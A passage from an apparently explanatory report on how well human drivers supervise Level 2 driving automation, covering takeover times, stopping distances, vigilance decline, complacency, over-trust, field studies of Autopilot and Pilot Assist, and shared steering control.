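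The time budget is the time between the takeover tone and the moment the car would reach the obstacle. If the budget is 7 seconds and the driver makes her first input after 3, she has 4 seconds left for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call this remainder the takeover buffer. It is negative if the car reaches the obstacle before her first input.

### What the measurements show

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of people under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among these averages, so it doesn't directly measure how much individual drivers differ.

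The range is so wide because drivers take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a prominent red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. For emergencies, the fairest figure is probably 2.25 seconds, the average over the 295 most urgent conditions.

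Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause. Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while looking at a screen or page without holding it added only about 0.3. Having their eyes closed beforehand slowed drivers by 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. A takeover request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds compared with no request. Age made no consistent difference.

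Averages like these make the fourth premise look weaker than its supporters suggest, but they don't explain why some drivers using Autopilot crashed. In over half of the Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA had an estimate, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, which should have been enough time if a distracted person needs only two or three.

Zhang and colleagues point out that published average takeover times leave out participants who never reacted. They add that collision risk depends on the slowest drivers and that their data can't show what time budget would be safe. Liang and colleagues list a 2018 experiment in which drivers were reading when a low-urgency takeover request came. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and older drivers took 4.33, with a standard deviation of 1.84. An older driver one standard deviation slower than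 average therefore needed about 6.2 seconds. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget set for the average driver is too short for many others.

Nearly all these studies gave drivers a signal. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times come from conditions without a takeover request, and even in those, something visible happened that the driver was supposed to respond to. In a silent failure, a driver who is looking at her phone gets no signal. Even if she could take over within two seconds of looking up, that wouldn't help, because nothing makes her look up.

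### Drivers who were told to keep watching

Two simulator studies from the University of Leeds are closer to Level 2. In *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, Merat and Jamson asked 39 drivers to keep monitoring the road while the car drove itself at 40 mph behind another vehicle. At three points the vehicle ahead braked at 6 m/s², harder than the automation could match. Each time, drivers could see the cause, such as a car pulling out of a side road, about three seconds before the brake lights came on.

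Participants braked 0.4 seconds after the vehicle ahead when driving themselves, and 1.90 seconds after it under automation. At the speed they were travelling, a car covers about 27 m in that extra second and a half. An alarm sounded before each impending collision, and most people under automation didn't brake until they heard it, including 37 of the 39 when a car emerged from the side road. Merat and Jamson could not tell whether the drivers had lost track of the traffic or had decided to trust the alarm, but either would be dangerous in a car whose alarm might not sound.

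Louw, Merat and Jamson's *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* used a desktop simulator to test a scene much like the San Antonio crash. Sixteen drivers aged 19 to 26 followed a car at 67 mph. For one minute they drove, watched the automation drive, or read aloud from a tablet. Then the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. The drivers began to steer later after automation than after manual driving, even if they had watched the road the whole time, and they swerved more sharply.

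But nobody crashed, and the study is often a better guide to what a prepared person can do than to what happens on a motorway at night. This is because a beep marked the moment the automation switched off, each participant met the stationary vehicle nine times, and a minute is too short to get very bored. Louw and colleagues conclude that physically controlling the car matters most, more than looking at the road. If they are right, a supervisor who only watches is already at a small disadvantage, though a sample of 16 is weak evidence for such a general claim.

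### Real cars and newer studies

Only five of the studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues suspect that simulators may discourage quick responses, because participants know they can't get hurt. The main on-road figures in the review by Liang and colleagues, taken from Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), are consistent with this. They cover 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Average times ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at another, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

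This is much faster than the simulator average. But the cases came from manufacturers, so the drivers were probably employees testing prototypes, who expected trouble and were paid to watch for it. Their times are a reasonable estimate for an engaged supervisor, but weak evidence about a commuter who has been reading her messages.

Recent experiments have mostly varied how much time drivers have to take over, and this changes how quickly they first respond surprisingly little. Shahini and colleagues (2023) gave drivers 5, 8 or 10 seconds, and the average response times were 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) tried 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and found averages between 2.07 and 3.47 seconds. Wu and colleagues nevertheless recommended giving drivers 15 seconds, about five times as long as their drivers took to respond.

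### Moving the wheel and understanding the road

The recommended time budgets are much longer than the takeover times because a driver can start steering before she knows where to steer. ISO describes the return to driving as a sensory, physical and cognitive recovery. Cameras and pedal sensors can time the first two, but no comparable event marks cognitive recovery. ISO adds that a person may drive worse than usual for a while after first intervening.

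The best-known time budget for taking over, seven seconds, comes from a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues. Their drivers took 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. Liang and colleagues report that even with seven seconds, the drivers had low situational awareness (a poor grasp of the surrounding traffic and what it was about to do). Other researchers have since doubted that seven seconds is enough for most people on real roads. In their guidance page for developers, *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf cite one study to support eight to ten seconds as enough to take over comfortably. Everyone in that study had ten seconds, half responded within 3.5, and the slowest took 6.7.

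A fast response can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In Philadelphia in March 2024, a driver with no reported automation swerved around two stopped cars at night, then lost control and hit the barriers. A test that measured only takeover time would count that response as a success.

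Good evidence shows that a distracted person makes a first input two to four seconds after a signal, and that some people take six seconds or more. There is weaker evidence that a person needs roughly seven to fifteen seconds to take over well, because researchers use different standards for "well", from avoiding a crash to feeling comfortable. One group of older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

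### A stopped car at 74 mph

The San Antonio speed was about 74 mph, or 33 m/s. Suppose a driver brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance to stop is her speed multiplied by her response time, plus the braking distance:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Braking alone takes 78 m. An attentive driver who responds in 1.5 seconds travels another 50 m before braking, so the total is 128 m. With the 2.25-second average response for urgent conditions, the total is 153 m. A driver who needs 7 seconds to put down a phone, understand the scene and brake travels 232 m before the car begins to slow, and needs 310 m to stop.

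How far ahead she can recognise a stopped car at night depends mostly on its lights. Low-beam headlights show a dark object roughly 60 to 100 m ahead. Reflectors on the back of a car can be visible from further away, and working tail lights from much further. But tail lights look the same on a moving car and a stopped one until the gap between them visibly widens. If the lights are 1.5 m apart and the car is 300 m away, they are 0.29 degrees apart to the approaching driver. One second later they are 0.32 degrees apart, a change that is easy to miss. From 100 m, at the same speed, the angle grows from 0.86 to 1.28 degrees in one second.

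The table shows how long a driver at 74 mph has to start braking, depending on where she recognises that the car has stopped.

| Recognition distance | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7 s |
| 150 m | 2.2 s |
| 200 m | 3.7 s |
| 300 m | 6.7 s |

A driver who needs seven seconds to respond is too late in every row. If the car becomes recognisable at 200 m, she hits it at full speed six seconds later, before she has braked. An attentive driver stops in time if she can recognise the car at 150 m, but at 100 m she still hits it at about 44 mph. Staying engaged is therefore necessary but not always sufficient, which is also true for anyone driving at this speed on low beams without automation.

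Swerving takes less distance than braking. Moving two metres sideways, accelerating at 4 m/s² first one way and then the other, takes about 1.4 seconds and 47 m. This saves nearly a second compared with braking, provided the next lane is empty and the driver knows it.

The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio avoided the Honda. According to the newspaper Newsday, a driver who avoided it told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, although a photograph in the NTSB report shows a hazard light lit after the crash. Whether or not the lights were working, an engaged driver could avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver may have had less warning, because the Chevrolet may have hidden the Honda until the Chevrolet swerved. But the swerve was itself a clue, since drivers often have a reason for changing lanes suddenly, and the NTSB found that the Ford's driver was distracted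 by the car's infotainment screen.

### If failures become rare

The first premise holds as long as there are some situations that controllers can't handle, even if these become rarer as controllers improve. Whether they become too rare to worry about depends on the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses.

Suppose a controller makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km and the driver misses one in a hundred. An uncorrected error then occurs once every million kilometres. If an improved controller makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver relaxes and misses one in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. These numbers are invented, but they show how a better controller can leave the car no safer if the driver's attention declines along with the errors.

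Bloomfield and colleagues describe a second effect in the testing of driverless cars. Safety drivers report the hazardous behaviour they notice and engineers correct it, so the errors that remain are increasingly ones that safety drivers find hard to detect. Supervision therefore becomes harder each year, even for someone whose attention never wavers.

If a controller makes so few dangerous errors that it is acceptably safe alone, a supervisor adds little. Martens and van den Beukel say that expecting a driver to stay involved while the automation is fully capable of handling the situation is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". But a manufacturer that believes its own car is this safe should be willing to stop relying on the driver, because it can't consistently say that failures are too rare to need a supervisor and that the supervisor is responsible for catching them.

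### If the controller can report its own limits

At Level 3, the manufacturer promises that the controller will give the driver notice in time to take over. If that promise holds, the driver doesn't have to stay engaged before anything goes wrong and may read.

At high speed, a car can give its driver several seconds to take over only if it detects the obstacle from far away. Suppose a Level 3 car at 74 mph relied on its driver to brake for a stationary vehicle and gave her seven seconds to respond. The controller would have to recognise the vehicle from 310 m away. A controller that could do this could also brake by itself, with more than 230 m to spare. Takeover requests therefore make sense mainly for problems that are known well ahead, such as roadworks on the car's map, or that the car can tolerate for a while, such as the loss of one of several sensors. The car has to handle sudden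 obstacles without the driver's help.

The promise is much easier to keep at low speed. At 60 km/h, driving for seven seconds and then braking hard takes 137 m, less than half the distance. This is probably one reason Mercedes-Benz first offered Drive Pilot for slow motorway traffic.

A Level 3 controller is designed to issue a request when the driver needs to take over, but it may misread the road and issue none. A driver who is reading when this happens is in a worse position than a Level 2 supervisor, because she was told she didn't need to watch the road.

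### If the car can stop itself

The third premise still applies to cars that slow down and stop when the driver ignores repeated alerts. Stopping in a live lane has its own dangers, as the crashes in Florida and Arizona showed. More fundamentally, something has to trigger the stop. The controller must detect either its own fault, in which case the failure is not silent, or that the driver has stopped paying attention.

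Koopman wants a Level 2 car that detects an inattentive driver to drive more cautiously and then, if she doesn't respond, stop somewhere suitable. Slowing down would give her more time to react. But the monitoring has to detect inattention quickly. The Ford in San Antonio classified a driver as distracted only after he had looked away from the road continuously for five seconds. At about 120 km/h, a car covers 167 m in that time. The NTSB also found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer.

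### If drivers practise

Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about one second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A car at 74 mph travels 33 m in one second, so the gain from practice is substantial. They recommend training drivers rather than inventing new kinds of alert.

However, participants usually practised within the same experiment, shortly before the second takeover, so the experiments don't show that the benefit would last for the months or years between two failures of a good controller. Many published averages also include some practice because participants repeated the trials. Drivers may therefore take longer to take over in a first emergency on a real road than the averages suggest.

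The drivers in the 2009 Leeds study had all practised switching the automation on and off and had been told to keep monitoring, but they still braked a second and a half later than when they were driving manually. Training can teach a driver to recognise a failing controller and respond to it, but this helps only if she is watching. The manufacturers' drivers responded quickly and were probably both trained and attentive, which supports this reading. The objection is therefore a reason to train supervisors, but they must still be engaged.

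### What Level 4 changes

A Level 4 controller provides its own fallback, so it no longer matters whether a disengaged person could respond in 1 second or 15. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a human may still take over at Level 4 after the car leaves its operating domain, and that researchers have studied people taking over after sleeping.

Silent failures, which the controller doesn't detect, can still happen at Level 4. If the controller fails to recognise a stationary car, that failure won't trigger a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and no human is watching to brake instead. The manufacturer has to make such failures rare enough to accept without a supervisor, using sensors that fail in different ways and a speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can reliably see. At Level 2, the manufacturer may leave those failures to the supervisor, who can catch them only if she is already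 watching.

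## Why people stop supervising reliable automation

Most people can supervise a Level 2 car attentively for a few minutes, but staying attentive for months is much harder when the controller rarely makes a mistake.

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan are each in a Level 2 car that is heading for a stationary van and won't brake. Anna has been watching an empty motorway for an hour and notices the van late. Ben is answering a message, because the car has always braked before. Carla is looking straight at the van but expects the car to stop. Dan realises at once that he has to act, but he has hardly driven by hand for two years, so he swerves too hard and loses control. These four failures have different causes, which need different tests, although people often call them all complacency.

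| | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline (Anna) | She detects fewer events the longer she watches | Compare her detection early and late in one watch, and again after a break |
| Complacency (Ben) | He checks the controller too rarely because it has worked so far, usually while something else occupies him | Count his checks, then take away the other task or vary the controller's reliability |
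| Over-trust (Carla) | She believes the controller can do something it can't | Ask what she expects it to do and compare that with what it does |
| Skill loss (Dan) | He steers and brakes worse than he used to | Switch the automation off with plenty of notice and compare his driving with his earlier driving |

Trusting the car too much can lead a driver to stop supervising it. Ben may be answering his messages for that reason, or he may know that the car sometimes fails and be gambling that it won't in the next ten seconds.

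### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more signs of German submarines the longer they patrolled, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research on monitoring, reports that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He published his clock test in 1948.

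In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test in which people watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

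Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end of the second hour. A half-hour break restored it completely. People who were also waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when the call came and a voice urged them to try harder. Another group also watched a second display showing an aircraft. Mackworth told them to expect more skips while the aircraft was in a danger zone, but knowing this made no difference to their performance.

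People in these studies detected fewer signals over time, but they didn't stop noticing them altogether after half an hour, as some retellings suggest. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to a little above 50. Even the smallest of these declines would matter in a car, because a supervisor who catches 75 percent of errors instead of 85 percent misses two-thirds more of them.

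It is less clear what declines. A driver who fails to brake for a stopped van may not have noticed it, or she may have noticed something and waited to be sure. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. It assumes that everything she looks at gives her some evidence of danger, that real dangers give more of it on average, and that the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = (average evidence from real dangers − average evidence from harmless things) / standard deviation

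A driver's criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she brakes. If her criterion rises, she misses more dangers but also brakes less often when there is no danger. If her sensitivity falls and her criterion stays the same, she misses more dangers without that drop in false alarms.

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion for reporting a signal rose during a watch while sensitivity (d′) held steady, but J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. Researchers have argued about this ever since, and recent work has cast doubt on the fall in sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* also gives credence to a simpler possibility, that people stop attending for a while because they look away, doze or think about something else. During these lapses they report neither real signals nor false ones, so the data look much like the result of a rising criterion combined with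 falling sensitivity.

When signals are rare, it is sensible to require more evidence before reporting one, but this higher criterion makes a good controller harder to supervise. The National Academies review reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when signals are frequent. Watchers in Mackworth's clock test had 36 signals an hour. The driver of a good Level 2 car may go weeks without the car making a dangerous error, so the clock test probably overestimates how well she would detect one.

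A road, however, is more interesting to watch than a clock. In several experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for hours, and although they missed many signals throughout, their detection hardly declined. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second break every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline in detection. This kind of tiredness may therefore be a driver's smallest problem, at least on short or busy trips.

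### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a 24-person experiment that appears to be the first of the two.

Each participant worked on a simulated flight deck, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, switching pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervising an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the automation was supposed to correct them. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, which would be called a silent failure in a car, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the odd gauge and press a key.

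For half the participants, the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) for some and 9 (56 percent) for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Averaged over the session, both halves had the same number of malfunctions to catch for themselves.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. After that, people with variable automation did better in every block. From the fifth block on, they caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed, while people with constant automation caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

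The 1993 paper also reports that people detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This distinguishes complacency from vigilance decline. Mackworth's watchers got worse with nothing else to do, while the 1993 participants got worse because they had other work and the automation seemed to be handling the gauges. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, which may have lowered everyone's detection but can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had the same instructions.

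In one experiment, people whose automation caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions supervised it no worse than people whose automation caught 56 percent. This fits badly with the usual lesson that better automation makes worse supervisors. Supervision suffered when the rate stayed constant, whether it was high or low. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest difference, and its automation failed every five minutes, far more often than a modern car's does, so the result is weak evidence about very reliable controllers. It does suggest that drivers relax once a controller becomes predictable, even if it still fails often.

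Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Takeover experiments showed that drivers can learn to take over faster with practice, but that is a different skill from continuing to check the automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies, step by step

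*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Designers make errors too, and these can now cause problems in the plant. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

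Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes the output of a process with a few well-judged adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overcorrects, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

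He also has no current mental picture of the process. Operators who were about to run a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. Automation can also hide the first signs of trouble by correcting for them. For example, a car could steer a little harder against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre until it can't compensate any more.

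Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, though it sounds easier than taking over. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's data don't support a claim that strong. If she is right, the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator also can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the owners installed the computer to make decisions faster and better than he does. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

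"Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because they need a person so rarely that their operators get almost no practice at work.

Some of this doesn't apply to cars, because a driver's monitoring job is easier than the plant operator's. She can see through the windscreen that the car is drifting out of its lane, without following the controller's calculations. As long as she watches the road, she can also see what the traffic is doing.

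Drivers could plausibly lose skill by relying on automation, but there is little evidence that they do. In a simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the automation for ten, and then took it back. They repeated this four times and performed no worse on returning than before, but ten minutes is far too short to lose a skill. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. Most drivers already do something similar, since they drive part of nearly every trip themselves. Skill loss may be less of a concern than people learning to drive in a car that does most of the driving. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in industry, where the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them manually.

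Bainbridge held that if a process can fail within a few seconds with no earlier sign, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that can't be done and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car breaks this rule whenever its controller suddenly makes a dangerous error and the manufacturer is relying on the driver to correct it.

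### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Human Factors, 2018), a test-track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues returned to two of the study's experiments, with 76 drivers, and timed what each driver did in the final seconds.

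Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told all the participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they would have to intervene. Sixteen participants read this in written instructions and 60 had classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder. Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel.

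After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest, and an object was visible in the lane 206 m ahead, about 11 seconds away. It was either a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon. The lead car soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it about 60 m, or 3 seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give any warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object, although all but one driver had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed, and it didn't make them steer sooner. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't. Of those who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

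Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported after the test that they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Drivers in both groups showed visible surprise at about the same moment, typically 7.5 seconds before they reached the object. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.10 seconds before, which at 70 km/h is 37 m and 21 m away. The high-trust drivers therefore seem to have noticed the problem as early as the low-trust drivers but acted later.

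A driver supervising automation can be watching the road and still not be ready to act. Someone driving by hand who sees an obstacle getting closer knows that nobody else will brake. A supervisor has to decide whether the controller will deal with it, and for a while she can't tell, because a car that is about to brake looks exactly like one that isn't. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27 m to stop, so a controller could wait until 1.4 seconds before impact and still stop in time. A driver who waits until then to see whether the car brakes has almost no time left to act. Pipkorn and colleagues explain delayed responses similarly, suggesting that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle come closer before they sense that something is wrong.

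The study has weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after they had hit or avoided the object, so the outcome may have changed their answers. They also knew they were on a test track, and a few may not have minded running over a garbage bag. But the balloon car looked like something nobody would drive into on purpose, and 8 of the 30 people who met it crashed, nearly the same rate as with the bag. Looking at the road may still matter, since about 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to it during the half hour before.

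*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found a similar gap between when drivers looked at a hazard and when they acted on it. When pedestrians and other hazards appeared, drivers in hands-off Level 2 made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when driving manually, and with less time left before a collision. In manual driving, most people acted before a hazard became urgent. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which they suspect was a statistical accident.

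### The thousandth stop sign

Koopman uses stop signs to illustrate how over-trust grows. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one or will switch the feature off. But after a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that anybody would still be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth.

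The example is hypothetical, but the psychology behind it is well supported. Koopman adds that drivers learn about each of a car's abilities separately. If a car handles traffic lights well and stop signs badly, its driver will relax at the lights and stay alert at the signs. A warning in the owner's manual won't change this much, because she learns what to expect from what the car does every day. Koopman therefore thinks a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows she has to stop it herself.

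As the previous section showed, a better controller can leave the car no safer if the driver misses more of its errors. To state the condition exactly, let λ be the rate of dangerous errors and m the share that the driver misses. If an update changes λ₁ to λ₂ and m₁ to m₂, the car becomes safer only if

λ₂ / λ₁ < m₁ / m₂

In words, the error rate must fall by a larger factor than the chance that the driver misses an error rises. This assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than before and that people don't drive more.

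A more reliable car can run more stop signs if its driver pays less attention, as some invented numbers for Koopman's example illustrate. If a car fails at half the signs and its alert driver misses one failure in a thousand, together they run 5 signs in every 10,000. If a car fails at one sign in a thousand and its relaxed driver misses nine failures in ten, they run 9 in every 10,000, although the car fails 500 times less often. If engineers improve that car until it fails at one sign in 10,000, they run only one in every 10,000, even if the driver stops watching completely.

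The last case comes out well because m can't rise above 1. Once the driver catches none of the controller's errors, any further improvement in the controller makes the car safer. The middle range is dangerous because the controller is reliable enough that the driver relaxes, but it still makes errors she needs to catch.

The start and end of that stretch are hard to determine for real cars. To measure m for a controller that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 km, researchers would have to watch each driver for months to see a single error.

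### What drivers do on ordinary roads

Researchers can at least watch what drivers do between errors. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers cars with driver assistance and recorded them for four weeks. Some drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The researchers counted a driver as disengaged if she was handling and looking at electronics or had taken her hands off the wheel.

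When the volunteers first got the cars, they were disengaged about equally often with and without automation, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) summary *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial. Given the Volvo test-track results, taking both hands off the wheel is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Handling a phone is more worrying, because a driver who is looking at it is not watching the road.

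Manufacturers keep changing their software, so Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, using data collected over three years. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes the participants as 29 volunteers in the same Volvo model and reports that not all of them watched the road as closely as they were supposed to. Each volunteer again had the car for four weeks, which is long enough to show habits forming but too short to show whether they get worse or level off over the following months.

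Some people stop supervising in less than a month. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study with Tesla users, one driver recalled "just not paying attention" when the car was new. Another, while listening to music or talking on the phone, forgot to nudge the steering wheel until the car beeped and told the driver to take over.

Surveys give an idea of how common over-trust is. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which covered three Level 2 systems, 53 percent of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners and found that many whose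 cars required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods. Some owners of hands-free systems made the opposite mistake and didn't know they could let go. The survey excluded another 1,491 people who failed a test on reading their car's display, so owners in general may understand their cars less well than the respondents did.

The main evidence on the other side is a 2019 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, in which Lex Fridman and colleagues reported that drivers "maintain functional vigilance" when they use Autopilot, meaning that they still respond in time when it matters. They recorded Tesla owners on real trips, with Autopilot driving 34.8 percent of the miles. Among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, they found about 8,700 of what they called tricky situations. According to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on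 the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent of these situations and responded quickly to it in 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other", and no driver was slow or missed the problem.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot were unfounded. The article criticised the researchers for relying too much on machine learning and avoiding the difficult questions about how people and automation interact.

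A more specific problem is that the researchers chose their cases in a way that was bound to include few missed problems. They started from disengagements, so in each case Autopilot had stopped driving, often because the driver had stepped in. If a driver was looking at her phone while the car drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed engaged and the episode isn't in the data. The sample is also small for rare events. The recordings cover 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot, while American drivers have roughly one fatal crash in 80 million miles. The participants were also owners of an expensive new technology who knew that researchers were recording them.

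The thousands of timely responses are still evidence against the idea that drivers stop paying attention altogether. But these drivers were supervising a controller that needed a lot of help. By the study's figures, Autopilot was disengaged at least once every six miles, and a tricky situation came up about every 13. Koopman would expect people to stay alert in a car like that. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people supervise a controller that needs help once in several thousand miles.

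A later MIT study used drivers' glances to measure attention. According to Input, a technology site, the study examined 290 occasions on which drivers themselves switched Autopilot off. Electrek reports that drivers paid noticeably less attention to the road when Autopilot was on. This is compatible with the earlier MIT result, because a driver can look away more often and still look back in time if problems occur often enough to keep her in the habit of looking back.

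## Sharing the steering instead of taking turns

Drivers stop supervising partly because a good controller leaves them so little to do. One remedy is shared control, in which the driver keeps steering alongside the controller and feels what it is about to do as a force on the wheel.

### Adding forces or averaging commands

Engineers have two main ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and an electric motor both apply torque to the steering wheel, which turns in the direction of the sum. The link between the steering wheel and the front wheels is unchanged, so the steering wheel's position always shows the driver where the car is steering. The lane-keeping assistance in many current cars is a basic version of haptic shared control.

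The driver can overpower the controller only if the engineers limit the motor's torque. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches advanced driving with an adjustable amount of help. At the highest setting, the motor also cancels any torque the student applies, so she can't affect the steering even with her hands on the wheel.

In blended control, software mixes the two commands before they reach the front wheels. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula, which in this report's notation is

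u = α·u(human) + (1 − α)·u(controller)

Here u is the steering command the car carries out, and α is the driver's authority, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the driver drives manually, and at α = 0 the controller drives alone. Blending suits steer-by-wire cars, in which an electronic signal replaces the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

### The same wrong lane line in both designs

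Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s through roadworks, in a straight lane with 0.9 m to spare on either side. The controller follows an old painted line that bends left with a radius of 600 m, which requires turning the steering wheel 6 degrees left. The driver can see that the lane goes straight, so she holds the wheel straight.

In the haptic design, the motor pulls left with 2 N·m, the most its engineers allow and about the pull of a one-kilogram bag hanging from the rim. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten, the driver has to pull right with 2 N·m to keep the wheel still. The car then goes straight, and she can feel that the controller is steering against her. If she pulls with only 0.5 N·m, the wheel starts turning left. If she has let go, the car follows the old paint and reaches the edge of its lane in 1.1 seconds.

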